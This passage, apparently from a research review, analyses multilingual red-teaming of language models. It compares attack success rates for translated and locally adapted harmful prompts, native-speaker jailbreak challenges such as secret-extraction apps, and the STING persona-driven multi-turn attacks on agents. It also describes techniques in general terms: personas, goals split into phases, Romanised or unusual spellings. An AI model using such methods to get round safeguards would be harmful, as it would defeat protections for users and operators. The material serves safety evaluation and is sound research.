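|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0 → 51.8 | 37.6 → 44.7 | 38.5 → 49.3 | 59.8 → 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2 → 30.6 | 17.8 → 23.0 | 24.4 → 33.5 | 62.7 → 69.6 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 25.4 → 35.8 | 35.4 → 46.4 | 58.9 → 68.2 | 68.2 → 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.6 → 34.4 | 12.8 → 21.0 | 22.0 → 40.2 | 15.6 → 34.2 |
| Average | 29.1 → 38.2 | 25.9 → 33.8 | 36.0 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 60.1 |

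The ASR was higher for adapted prompts in all 16 combinations of language and model, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. With 500 prompts in each set, chance could produce a difference of about six points, so the small increases for Llama in Korean and EXAONE in Khmer are weak evidence on their own. But chance is unlikely to explain increases in all 16 combinations, even though the results aren't fully independent because all four models received the same prompts.

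The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the earlier Korean study, Kim and colleagues found that adaptation raised Llama's ASR by 15.6 points, from 28.2% to 43.8%, compared with 2.8 points in the table. Adaptation raised the ASR of Qwen and EXAONE by 8 to 11 points in both studies.

Adapted prompts also had a higher ASR in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and harm category. The four exceptions were false information in Korean (15.5 points lower), illegal activities in Khmer (9.2) and Japanese (1.5), and sensitive information about organisations in Korean (3.0). Choi and colleagues do not explain the large difference for false information in Korean.

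The researchers interpret the rises as a risk profile for each country. The largest rises, all between 20 and 25 points, were for sexual content in Japanese, false information in Thai, illegal activities in Korean, and bias and hate in Khmer. However, each category has only about 42 prompts per language, so a different selection could easily change a result by 10 points. Privacy violations rose by 10 to 15 points in every language, which fits the researchers' suggestion that people share personal data on similar kinds of platform everywhere.

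### Models rank the languages differently

Khmer had the highest average ASR, as expected of a low-resource language. But Gemma failed less often in Khmer than in Thai, with both translated and adapted prompts. EXAONE failed more often in Khmer than in Thai, and its ASR on translated Khmer prompts was more than four times Gemma's. EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG that specialises in Korean, was safest in Korean.

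How the languages rank also depends on the requests. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same version of Llama complied with harmful requests two and a half times as often in Japanese as in Thai. With the translated prompts in this study, its attack success rate was about the same in both languages.

Adaptation can change which model looks safer. Gemma had a slightly lower ASR than Qwen with translated Thai prompts (22.0% against 24.4%), but a clearly higher one with adapted prompts (40.2% against 33.5%). This could matter to a Thai company choosing a model for an assistant such as *Jingjai*, which answers employees' questions about insurance and nearby hospitals.

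Gemma's ASR rose by an average of 15 points, about twice as much as any other model's. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so Gemini may be especially good at writing prompts that work on Gemma. *JMedEthicBench* found this kind of advantage for Claude, whose scripts were unusually effective against Claude models, but not for Gemini.

### What else changes when a prompt is adapted

GPT-4.1 scored each prompt from 0 to 3 for cultural depth. In the Korean version of the scale, replacing New York with Seoul earns 1 point. A prompt about a distinctively Korean problem, such as fraud involving *jeonse* (a large deposit that tenants pay instead of monthly rent), earns 2. The translated prompts averaged 0.17 across the four languages, while the averages for the adapted prompts ranged from 1.40 in Thai to 2.51 in Khmer.

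Choi and colleagues' conclusion that translated prompts differ systematically from what real users write is plausible, but their study includes no messages from real users. A direct translation will almost inevitably score low on local content, so the scores mainly confirm that the two sets of prompts differ as intended. Greater depth also doesn't predict a larger effect, because Thai had the smallest gain in depth and the largest rise in attack success rate.

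Adaptation can also change how serious a request is. Dodging the draft is more serious than dodging jury service, so a model might refuse the Thai version for that reason alone. Other requests could become milder when adapted, and models might answer them more often. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean test that combines text and images, tells its adapting model to preserve each request's intent, tone, length and level of safety, and to leave a request unchanged if it cannot be adapted substantively. In the four-language study, experts checked the intent, but the researchers report no control for length or severity.

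Adapted prompts may also contain more detail, because a model fills in missing elements before adding local material. Choi and colleagues measured this with a score out of 5:

completeness = 5 × (0.8 × share of required elements present + 0.2 × share of optional elements present)

For illegal activities, for example, the required elements are an action and a target, and the optional ones are a method and a condition. Adaptation raised the average completeness score from 3.24 to 4.61 in Japanese but only from 4.17 to 4.31 in Thai. Yet the ASR rose most in Thai and least in Japanese, the opposite of what we would expect if completeness explained the increase. In five Thai categories, completeness fell, sometimes substantially, while the ASR rose by 3 to 20 points.

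The Japanese comparison is less convincing. The translated prompts for toxic language scored 0.56 for completeness in Japanese and 4.73 in Korean, although a faithful translation should keep the same elements in any language. The two sets may have used different seeds, Gemini may have omitted details from the Japanese versions, or GPT-4.1 may have scored the languages differently. Toxic language and sexual content had by far the largest gains in completeness in Japanese, and they also had the largest rises in ASR. Missing details in the translations could therefore explain part of the Japanese gap.

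GPT-4.1's quality scores are also inconsistent between studies. It gave translated Korean prompts about 1 out of 5 for plausibility in the earlier study and 4.22 in the later one, although both used the same five questions. The prompts may have differed, but such a large change makes it risky to rely on small differences in the scores.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate detail from culture with four sets of 600 prompts. Two were in English and two in Korean, with a generic and a detailed set in each language. The detailed English prompts had an American or other Western setting, and the detailed Korean ones had a Korean setting. The table gives the ASR in per cent:

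| Model | English, generic | English, detailed | Korean, generic | Korean, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7 | 8.6 | 32.4 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 13.6 | 21.9 | 18.1 | 23.1 |

More detailed prompts made Llama safer in English but less safe in Korean. The researchers argue that details help a model recognise a threat in a familiar culture but not in an unfamiliar one. The Llama results support this, but the EXAONE results do not. Detail raised EXAONE's attack success rate by more in English (8 points) than in Korean (5 points), so detail alone could explain the effect of adaptation for that model.

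The researchers also report a 35-point "culture effect" for Llama, which is the difference between the two detailed sets. But those sets differ in both language and setting. Separating the effects of language and setting would require English prompts about Korea and Korean prompts about the United States, and the experiment had neither.

A comparison within Korean is more informative. Averaged over four models, directly translated prompts had an ASR of 17.3%. Fixed templates filled with Korean names and places had almost the same rate, 17.9%, while the full adaptations reached 28.1%. Local names and places evidently make little difference by themselves, so the higher rate for the full adaptations must come from their richer material, their more varied wording, or both.

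Two other differences could favour the adapted prompts in the four-language study. Experts checked that the adapted prompts sounded natural, but the researchers describe no such check for the translations, and a clumsy translation can lower the ASR because the model fails to understand it. The English seeds were also public, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them. That training might carry over more easily to a close translation than to a new local scenario.

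### Thai prompts from two sources

*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) is a larger Thai test that avoids the problem of unchecked translations. It tested 24 models with 1,954 prompts in Thai. About 48% are translations from an English test set, Do-Not-Answer, which Thai speakers reviewed and refined. The other 52% concern Thai life and culture. Some use local slang or name Thai companies, some repeat false stories catalogued by the country's Anti-Fake News Center, and others ask for help breaking rules from a book on Thai manners.

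The tests used no persona or attack plan, and each was again a single message and reply. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies separately, and the researchers averaged the two ASRs. Gemini gave every model a lower ASR than GPT-4.1 did, but the two judges ranked the models in almost the same order.

Thai-specific prompts had a consistently higher attack success rate than the general ones. Thai speakers had corrected the translations, so awkward wording probably doesn't explain the difference. The result supports the argument behind SEA-Guard that translated data misses local dangers.

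But the prompts are not matched pairs, so the two groups differ in subject as well as in setting. A model may describe a breach of etiquette because it seems trivial, but refuse a general prompt asking for help with a crime. In that case, milder requests would partly explain the higher Thai-specific ASR. The general prompts also come from a test set published in 2023, so developers had time to train against it.

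Ukarapol and colleagues found that models with extra training on Thai or other Southeast Asian text were not consistently safer than the models they were built from. This is only weak evidence against ignorance of Thailand being the main cause, because further training can damage a model's safeguards while teaching it about the country.

Local law affects the tests as well as the models. To comply with Thai regulations, the researchers left the prompts about the monarchy out of the public version, which has 1,889 prompts. Other teams therefore cannot fully repeat the test on the monarchy, one of the most distinctively Thai subjects.

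### Changing language and place separately

The Korean and Thai studies always pair a language with the country where people speak it. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) partly separated language from country by testing disinformation in English and Spanish for the United States, and in English and Hindi for India.

The researchers collected 9,815 articles from fact-checking websites and grouped the false claims into 501 broader stories. For each story, GPT-4o drew up a map of the people, places and events involved, then wrote a request for a misleading social media post. There was no persona, and each request was a single message. GPT-4o also served as the judge. The table gives the ASR in per cent for four models from 2024:

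| Model | English, US | Spanish, US | English, India | Hindi, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.4 | 97.3 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.6 | 55.4 | 85.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.4 | 17.6 | 36.1 | 39.3 |

Changing the country while keeping English made almost no difference to the GPT models and raised the ASR of the Llama models by 3 and 7 points. Changing the language within a country sometimes had a much larger effect, but not always in the expected direction. On Llama 70B, the ASR was 27 points lower in Spanish than in English. In India, all four models did slightly worse in Hindi than in English.

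Local content may still matter, even though place had a small effect. Every request came from real local stories, so the test compares content from different countries rather than local content with translated content. The GPT models also answered nearly every request, which left little room for differences to appear.

The results also depended on how GPT-4o wrote the requests. When GPT-4o worked from single claims instead of whole stories, GPT-4o mini's ASR in English was 84% for American claims and 65% for Indian ones. When GPT-4o saw all the claims in a story but no map, both Llama models did slightly better in Hindi than in English. The Spanish advantage on Llama 70B appeared with all three methods, but it could reflect subject matter as well as language, because Spanish-language fact-checkers may cover different stories from English-language ones.

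The content of the stories depended much more on the country than on the language. The people who appeared most often overlapped strongly between languages within a country, but not at all between the two countries. In both countries, models most often refused stories about public health. In the United States, the other refusals mainly concerned foreign wars and public figures, while in India they mainly concerned religious conflict and politicians. Models can therefore have different weaknesses in different places even when the ASR is similar.

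As a check, two people familiar with each country graded a sample of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement with each other and with GPT-4o was 0.96 for the United States and 0.65 for India. One of the Indian reviewers was much more reluctant to call a reply harmful, so India's lower score reflects personal judgement more than any obvious failure by GPT-4o.

### How much comes from language and how much from content

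The four-language study allows a rough comparison of the two effects. The first column below is the gap between each model's safest and least safe languages with translated prompts. The others give its average and largest rises from adaptation. All figures are in percentage points:

| Model | Gap between languages | Average rise from adaptation | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
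| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.9 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 42.8 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.2 | 15.0 | 18.6 |

For Llama, Qwen and EXAONE, the choice of language mattered much more than adaptation. Qwen's gap between languages comes mostly from Khmer. Without Khmer, the gap falls to 6.6 points, slightly less than Qwen's average rise from adaptation. Llama's gap falls by about half, to 11.4 points, while EXAONE's is still 33.5 points because it also failed often in Thai. For Gemma, adaptation mattered more than language even with Khmer included.

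Errors in translation and grading may contribute to the gap between languages, and GPT-4.1 is most likely to misread replies in Khmer. Added detail and changes in severity also contribute to the rise from adaptation. The evidence is strong that locally adapted prompts expose failures that translations miss, but it does not show that unfamiliarity with the local culture causes all of them.

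## Native speakers as testers: African languages, Khmer and Romanised Thai

A tester who speaks the language can write natural messages, respond to a refusal and recognise a harmful reply without a translator or an automatic judge. But testers differ in skill and persistence, which can change the results as much as the language does.

### Four African languages

In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski compared machine-translated attacks with attacks by native speakers. They began with 537 English conversations in which people had got past a model's safeguards. They used Google Translate to translate the user's messages into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, then back into English. The automated test used only the 55 conversations, about a tenth of the total, whose back-translations were closest to the original.

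Software sent these messages in a fixed order to seven commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, all since overtaken by newer ones. Human testers then tested three of the seven models. They corrected the first machine-translated message, sent it, and continued in their own words for up to ten messages, using the start of the English conversation as a guide. Kiswahili had one tester and the other languages had three each.

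Neither version used a persona, and the attack plan was an English conversation. The user messages were in the language under test, while nothing in the set-up fixed the language of the replies. The researchers graded the automated conversations from English translations, but the human testers judged their own conversations. The table gives the ASR in per cent:

| Language | Fixed script | Human testers | Lowest and highest tester |
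|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | 79.5 and 93.8 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | 86.7 and 91.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | one tester |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | 29.2 and 78.8 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | 36.7 and 74.1 |

The study's main comparison is 59.84% with scripts against 75.82% with human testers, a rise of about 16 percentage points. The scripted figure is the plain average of the five languages, but the plain average of the human results is 72.1%, which makes the rise about 12 points. The 75.82% figure probably counts every conversation equally, which would give extra weight to Afrikaans, where the testers seem to have held the most conversations.

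Marx and Dunaiski's English results cast doubt on their conclusion that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. The English script needed no translation, yet human testers raised its attack success rate by 15 points, more than in isiZulu (13), isiXhosa (12) or Kiswahili (1). Only Afrikaans gained more (20), and Google Translate already handled Afrikaans best. Most of the improvement therefore probably had other causes. Human testers could change tactics, stop as soon as they succeeded and decide for themselves what counted as success. The scripted averages also include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant of the seven models, while the human results do not.

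The study also reports a strong correlation between translation quality and ASR, from 0.87 to 0.92 depending on how the researchers measured quality. They seem to have calculated it from one average per language, since the published averages for the four African languages give similar values. With only four points, a correlation of 0.92 or stronger would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Models may also process isiXhosa less accurately regardless of translation quality, because it makes up 0.0007% of Common Crawl, compared with 0.0095% for Afrikaans. However, Kiswahili has the same share as Afrikaans and a lower ASR. Singhania and colleagues found little difference between human and machine translations of opening questions, though not in any of these languages.

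The results of two isiZulu speakers differed by almost 50 points, a larger gap than between any two languages in the table. The least successful isiZulu and isiXhosa testers did worse than the fixed script. In their conclusion, the researchers report much larger gains from human testers, 28.6 points for isiXhosa and 30.6 for isiZulu. These gains are close to the gaps between the script and the best tester in each language, so they reflect the skill of those two testers more than weaker safety in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

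### Singapore's English-Khmer contrast

A larger group of native speakers met in Singapore from 19 to 21 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, invited more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries, with backgrounds in AI, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), they had three hours to attack seven simulated apps in English and the same seven in a language of their own country. The apps ran on two small models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and a version of it from AI Singapore. Every participant solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six solved them all.

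The participants made their own plans, without simulated users or personas, and wrote their messages in English or the regional language. The apps' instructions were machine-translated into the regional language, and institutes in each country checked the translations. Each app held a secret string of characters, and a participant succeeded by getting the app to reveal it. This makes grading much easier than in most multilingual tests, because nobody has to decide whether a Khmer reply is harmful.

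IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated the share of attempts that succeeded, in per cent:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that hides the user's intent | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Unusual spellings or encodings | 21.6 | 52.5 |
| Appeals to authority, politeness or custom | 37.6 | 26.3 |
| Requests disguised as a task | 46.3 | 47.3 |

The regional apps were more vulnerable to most types of attack, as the report says, but unusual spellings account for nearly all of the average difference. The unweighted average of the other three types is 44% in both English and the regional languages. Appeals to authority, politeness or custom worked less often in the regional languages than in English, although the report presents local customs as a special weakness there.

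The best-known result comes from one participant testing one app. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, says this person needed 58 techniques and 1.09 hours to get the secret in English, but succeeded instantly in Khmer with one simple question. According to the later report, however, the participant used the same general question in both languages. If the summary is right, the attacks differed as well as the languages.

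Luck may also have played a part. The later report describes one Khmer question that made an app reveal its secret in one run but not in another, though only the secret string had changed. If such a question works half the time, it has an even chance of succeeding on the first try. The apps were also the same in both languages, so participants could apply what they had learned from one version to the other.

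In another English-Khmer example, an app protected a password in English but revealed it in Khmer. The English message asked indirectly for hints, while the Khmer one came from someone who said they were learning the language. IMDA acknowledges that this difference in framing may have affected the result. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), Darshini Ramiah of IMDA says the team cannot be sure which words or sentence patterns caused the app to respond differently. The result also depends on how leaks are graded. The testers recorded no leak in English, although the app hinted at gardening and the password was the name of a flower.

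To test whether Khmer makes an app less safe, a tester would need to send matched messages many times in both languages, preferably with several people. The challenge was better at finding techniques that a foreign team might miss. Singaporean participants found that everyday Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English, so simulated users that write only textbook Malay could miss failures that real users would find. A Japanese participant, however, succeeded with very formal wording. Vietnamese participants solved their easy challenges within half an hour, but Vietnamese messages worked much less well on apps in other regional languages.

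### Low attack rates caused by misunderstanding

In the African study, the models gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in isiZulu and isiXhosa than in the other languages. Many of these were probably comprehension failures, which lower the ASR even though the model has not refused. In tests with single messages, language clearly affected the mix of harmful, harmless and irrelevant replies but had no clear effect on the share that were harmful, so the ASR alone would not have shown the difference.

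*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, an October 2026 study by Anyanwu and colleagues, measured comprehension separately. The researchers sent six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. More than half were new requests about Nigerian life, and the others came from existing test sets with Nigerian details added. A Yoruba linguist corrected machine translations, while a native speaker translated the Pidgin version from scratch. Two native speakers per language judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood. The test had no persona or attack plan, and each conversation consisted of one message and one reply. All figures in the table are percentages:

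| Model | ASR, English | ASR, Yoruba | Refused, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 6 | 55 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 41 | 1 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Aya 101 | 60 | 25 | 0 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Qwen had the lowest Yoruba ASR, but it understood only 8% of the requests and refused 1%. Gemini's low ASR is much more reassuring because the model understood nearly all the requests and refused more than half of them. Llama 3.3 70B's share of harmful replies equals its share of understood requests, so it may have given a harmful answer to every Yoruba request it understood.

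That calculation fails for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave harmful replies to 11% of requests but understood only 8%. The model sometimes repeated the user's message word for word, and a repeated insult might count as harmful even if the model did not understand it.

Judging comprehension from replies to harmful requests can also underestimate it, because a model can understand a request and show no sign of it when refusing. By this measure, GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English requests, fewer than in Yoruba. It refused 47% of the English requests, and the judges probably gave little credit for understanding to replies that simply declined.

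### A Thai bank's assistant

Vulcan, a security company, checked comprehension before starting its attacks on Jingjai, the employee insurance assistant at KASIKORN Business Technology Group (KBTG), the technology arm of a large Thai bank. Jingjai should give facts but no recommendations. Vulcan tested it in English, Thai, mixed Thai and English, and Romanised Thai, which uses Latin letters and is known in Thailand as "karaoke".

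Vulcan tried 29 attack techniques on each of 11 threats in all four formats, for a total of 1,276 cases. The threats included leaks of internal information, fraud and investment advice, plus three local ones: insults to the monarchy, the border dispute with Cambodia, and bias based on where people live or their wealth. A model generated the cases and security experts reviewed them, but Thai speakers wrote the Romanised prompts. Vulcan also repeated attacks in separate sessions and ran a few multi-turn conversations. The case study, *Jingjai*, describes no personas and does not specify the language of the attack plans or the grading.

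Thai had a slightly higher ASR than English, but *Jingjai* gives no rates, so the size of the gap is unknown. Each format had 319 cases, and if the true ASR were 20% in both languages, chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points. The gap is a reason to test further in Thai, but it is weak evidence that the assistant is less safe in Thai.

In response to a Thai prompt, the assistant named specific shares to buy, although it was not supposed to give investment advice. It resisted the attacks about the monarchy and the border, but was biased against people from rural Thailand compared with people from Bangkok.

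Romanised Thai had a lower ASR, but Vulcan's analysis found that the assistant had not fully understood the messages. Vulcan calls this "false resilience". The protection was also unreliable, because the assistant evidently understood some messages. When asked in Romanised Thai how it prepared its answers, it began to describe its internal process in Thai script. An attack might therefore succeed if the user tried several spellings.

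Vulcan's initial language check was meant to confirm that the assistant could handle all four formats. The later misunderstandings suggest that the check was too easy. An assistant may understand a short question about insurance in Romanised Thai and still misunderstand a long, devious message.

Romanised text does not always cause this problem. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory speech in Bangla, found that models understood 84% of Romanised prompts and 89% of those in Bangla script. They reproduced the derogatory term slightly more often with Romanised text (95% against 93%). Testers therefore have to measure comprehension for each language and script.

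### How harmless questions reveal the problem

A good control question keeps the attack's language, script, length and manner of speaking, and changes only its purpose. In the airline example, the tester would replace the request for another passenger's seat with a request for the traveller's own seat, after a proper identity check. Each control needs a definite correct answer, so that a polite but empty reply does not pass.

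Suppose a tester sends the airline assistant 100 harmful requests and 100 matching harmless ones in each script, with these invented results:

| Result | Thai script | Romanised Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers to harmful requests | 30 | 18 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 65 | 22 |
| Irrelevant replies to harmful requests | 5 | 60 |
| Correct answers to harmless requests | 95 | 40 |

The assistant may be less likely to refuse a harmful request it understands in Romanised Thai than one in Thai script, even though its ASR is lower in Romanised Thai. It understood only 40 of the harmless Romanised requests. If it understood the same share of the harmful ones, it gave forbidden answers to 18 of the 40 it understood, or 45%. The equivalent figure in Thai script is 30 out of 95, or 32%.

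This adjustment is only a rough guide, because the messages a model understands may differ from the rest in difficulty or seriousness. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) restricted its analysis to prompts from which a model could correctly recover the request. This changed the measured effect from 5.3 percentage points in both Spanish and Chinese to 4.6 in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. The study uses these figures only to check its main results, because translation itself affects which prompts a model understands.

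Harmless controls can also rule out misunderstanding as the explanation for a gap. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models that take spoken input. When speakers mixed languages, compliance with harmless requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and off-topic replies rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. The ASR still rose from 16.4% to 20.9%, although poorer comprehension alone should have lowered it. Mixing languages therefore seems to have weakened the models' safeguards as well as their understanding.

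Testers should count refusals of harmless questions separately from irrelevant replies. In *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. But irrelevant replies were more common in the African languages. A tester who counted every wrong reply as a comprehension failure would have mistaken excessive caution for poor understanding.

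STING's tests of agents also include harmless tasks as a control. For text in unusual scripts, *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) instead tests what a model can recover separately from how it responds to the request.

### Understanding a request but answering badly

Some models understand a language better than they write it. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with persuasive harmful requests in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. A model wrote the requests in English, and Google Translate translated them. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and each test was a single message with no persona.

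The ASR for the Punjabi requests about illegal activities rose from 68.89% to 82.22% when the researchers told the model to answer in English, which is 24 more successful attacks out of 180. The 68.89% matches the Punjabi results for Google's Gemma 3 4B, so the experiment apparently covered only that small model.

The same model had an ASR of 88.9% when both requests and replies were in English. Changing only the reply language closed about two thirds of the 20-point gap between Punjabi and English. Poor Punjabi writing could explain this, because a weak or incomplete answer is less likely to count as a successful attack. But the added instruction could also have made the model more likely to comply in general. An instruction to answer in Punjabi would have been a useful comparison.

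Llama 3.1 8B shows more clearly how a low ASR can mislead. Its ASR was lower in Punjabi (65.1%) than in Hindi (71.6%), but it also clearly refused fewer requests in Punjabi (3.4%, compared with 15.3% in Hindi). A quarter of its Punjabi replies engaged with the request but did not give enough harmful content to count as a successful attack.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 replies in Chinese and Hindi from four small models, all of which a judge had labelled as not harmful. Only 40% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either gave no usable answer or declined because of the language. In larger and commercial models, refusals made up 70% to 91% of such replies.

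*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference across ten countries. It tested 27 local models, built for particular countries or languages, and ten leading international ones. Native speakers chose the underlying harmful requests, and models wrote and disguised 450 prompts per country in its main language, based partly on local crimes and institutions. There was no persona, the target had to reply in the local language, and GPT-5.2 was the main judge. Besides the ASR, the researchers measured the share of irrelevant or incoherent replies, which they call the neutral-safe rate.

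The international models almost never gave irrelevant replies, so a low ASR reflected refusals. Among the local models, those with low ASRs tended to give many irrelevant or incoherent replies (the correlation between the ASR and the neutral-safe rate was −0.81). The researchers call this pattern "comprehension-masked safety".

Part of this correlation is inevitable, as *XL-SafetyBench* acknowledges. Every reply is a successful attack, a refusal or an irrelevant reply, so the three shares add up to 100%. If every model refused exactly 10% of prompts, the correlation would be −1 even if they all understood the prompts. The results for individual models are better evidence. Seven of the local models had an ASR below 35%, and four of those gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals. Two of the models with the lowest ASRs, the French-English CroissantLLM and the Turkish Kumru-2B,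 also scored little better than guessing on a general knowledge test.

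## Persona-driven tests of agents in seven languages

Misunderstanding can hide weak safeguards in agents as well as in chatbots, because an agent that doesn't understand a harmful task can't carry it out. *Helpful to a Fault* tested agents with a system called STING (Sequential Testing of Illicit N-step Goal execution). Unlike the early chatbot studies, the paper found no consistent rise in attack success in lower-resource languages. The researchers presented STING at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

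### Four models behind one user

STING divides the work of the simulated user and the judge among four roles:

- The strategist invents an innocent-looking persona and splits the forbidden goal into phases.
- The attacker acts out the persona and writes the messages.
- The refusal detector decides whether the agent has refused, and explains why.
- The completion checker decides whether the agent has achieved the goal of the current phase.

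Gemini 3 Pro was the strategist, and Qwen3-Next, a downloadable model from Alibaba, played the other three roles. In one example, the persona is a radio host and the hidden goal is to publish a fabricated video of a politician.

If the agent refuses or leaves a phase unfinished, the attacker uses the judges' explanation to write a different message. Once the checker accepts the phase, the attacker moves on to the next one. The plan succeeds when the agent completes every phase within ten turns. STING tries up to ten plans, each in a new conversation, and stops at the first success. Each plan for a task has a different persona, situation and approach, so the results cannot isolate the persona's effect.

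The tasks come from AgentHarm, an existing English test of harmful agent behaviour. Each of the 44 tasks has four versions, which vary in detail and in whether they name the tools the agent should use. The resulting 176 prompts provide far fewer than 176 independent pieces of evidence, because they repeat the same 44 tasks.

The researchers ran the test in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. The personas and plans were in English, but the attacker wrote its messages directly in the test language, keeping technical details such as file names in English. The judges had English instructions but read the agent's replies in their original language. The researchers also had to adapt the simulated tools to accept other languages, a step that chatbot tests do not involve.

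### Single messages and multi-turn plans

STING has two measures of failure. The ASR is the share of prompts for which at least one plan succeeds. The AgentHarm score, out of 100, depends on hand-written checks, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order. The researchers took the highest score from all the plans they ran for each prompt. These are the average AgentHarm scores in English:

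| Target | Single message | Up to five plans | Up to ten plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

Newer models have since replaced all five. The scores of Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude roughly doubled with ten plans, while Gemini's rose by five points, which is within the margin of error.

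The comparison favours STING, because it sets the best of up to ten plans against a single message. Sending each single message ten times and keeping the highest score would show how much of the gain comes from more attempts. Extra attempts alone are not enough to beat single messages, though, because X-Teaming, a multi-turn method designed for chatbots, scored lower than they did on every model, even with five plans and access to the same tools.

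### Counting plans until the first failure

Two agents can have the same attack success rate (ASR) after ten plans even if one fails at the first plan and the other at the tenth. The researchers therefore recorded how many plans it took to make each agent fail. They analysed these counts with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment.

The discovery curve, *D*(*s*), gives the share of tasks that have failed by plan *s*. The area under it is a single number that rewards early success:

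area = *D*(1) + *D*(2) + … + *D*(10)

The researchers call this area Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. It would be 10 if every task failed at the first plan and 0 if no task ever failed.

The hazard is the chance that a plan succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed:

*h*(*s*) = (tasks that first fail at plan *s*) ÷ (tasks that survived all earlier plans)

A hazard ratio compares two languages by the chance that a new plan succeeds on a task where all earlier plans have failed. A ratio of 2 for Hindi relative to English would mean that this chance is twice as high in Hindi.

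Here is an invented test with five tasks and a limit of three plans:

| Task | First failure in English | First failure in Hindi | Language that failed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | plan 1 | plan 3 | English |
| B | plan 1 | plan 2 | English |
| C | plan 2 | plan 3 | English |
| D | plan 3 | plan 1 | Hindi |
| E | none | none | neither |

The ASR is 80% in both languages. The English discovery curve is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with an area of 1.8. The Hindi curve is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, with an area of 1.4. Three English tasks survive the first plan and one of them fails at the second, so the English hazard at plan 2 is one third.

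The researchers estimated the hazard ratio with a Cox model stratified by task. The model compares languages only within the same task, so an easy task cannot make one language look weak. With one run per language and no ties, the estimate is the number of tasks in which the Hindi run failed first divided by the number in which the English run did. In the example, this is 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. With so few tasks, the 95% interval would run from about 0.03 to 3.2, so the true ratio could easily be above 1.

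The Cox model also assumes that the ratio is the same at every plan. If agents were safer in Hindi against the first few plans but less safe against later ones, a single ratio would not show the change.

Survival analysis can count turns instead of plans, as *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) did for conversations under adversarial pressure. Conversations that its statistical models classified as high-risk had a median survival time of 4.2 turns, compared with about eight for low-risk ones. Counting plans is more useful for STING because STING used the same English plans for every language, so a Hindi conversation and an English one could follow the same script.

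### The results by language

Each cell gives the ASR in per cent, followed by the 95% interval for the hazard ratio compared with English:

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.2 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| Chinese | 85.2 (0.76–1.20) | 46.6 (0.73–1.38) | 60.2 (0.84–1.29) |
| French | 89.2 (0.95–1.44) | 50.6 (0.84–1.53) | 64.2 (1.04–1.64) |
| Ukrainian | 84.7 (0.73–1.16) | 50.6 (0.83–1.65) | 65.9 (1.11–1.79) |
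| Hindi | 83.0 (0.62–0.98) | 52.8 (0.98–1.95) | 65.3 (0.94–1.58) |
| Urdu | 88.6 (0.80–1.35) | 46.6 (0.79–1.47) | 68.8 (1.18–2.08) |
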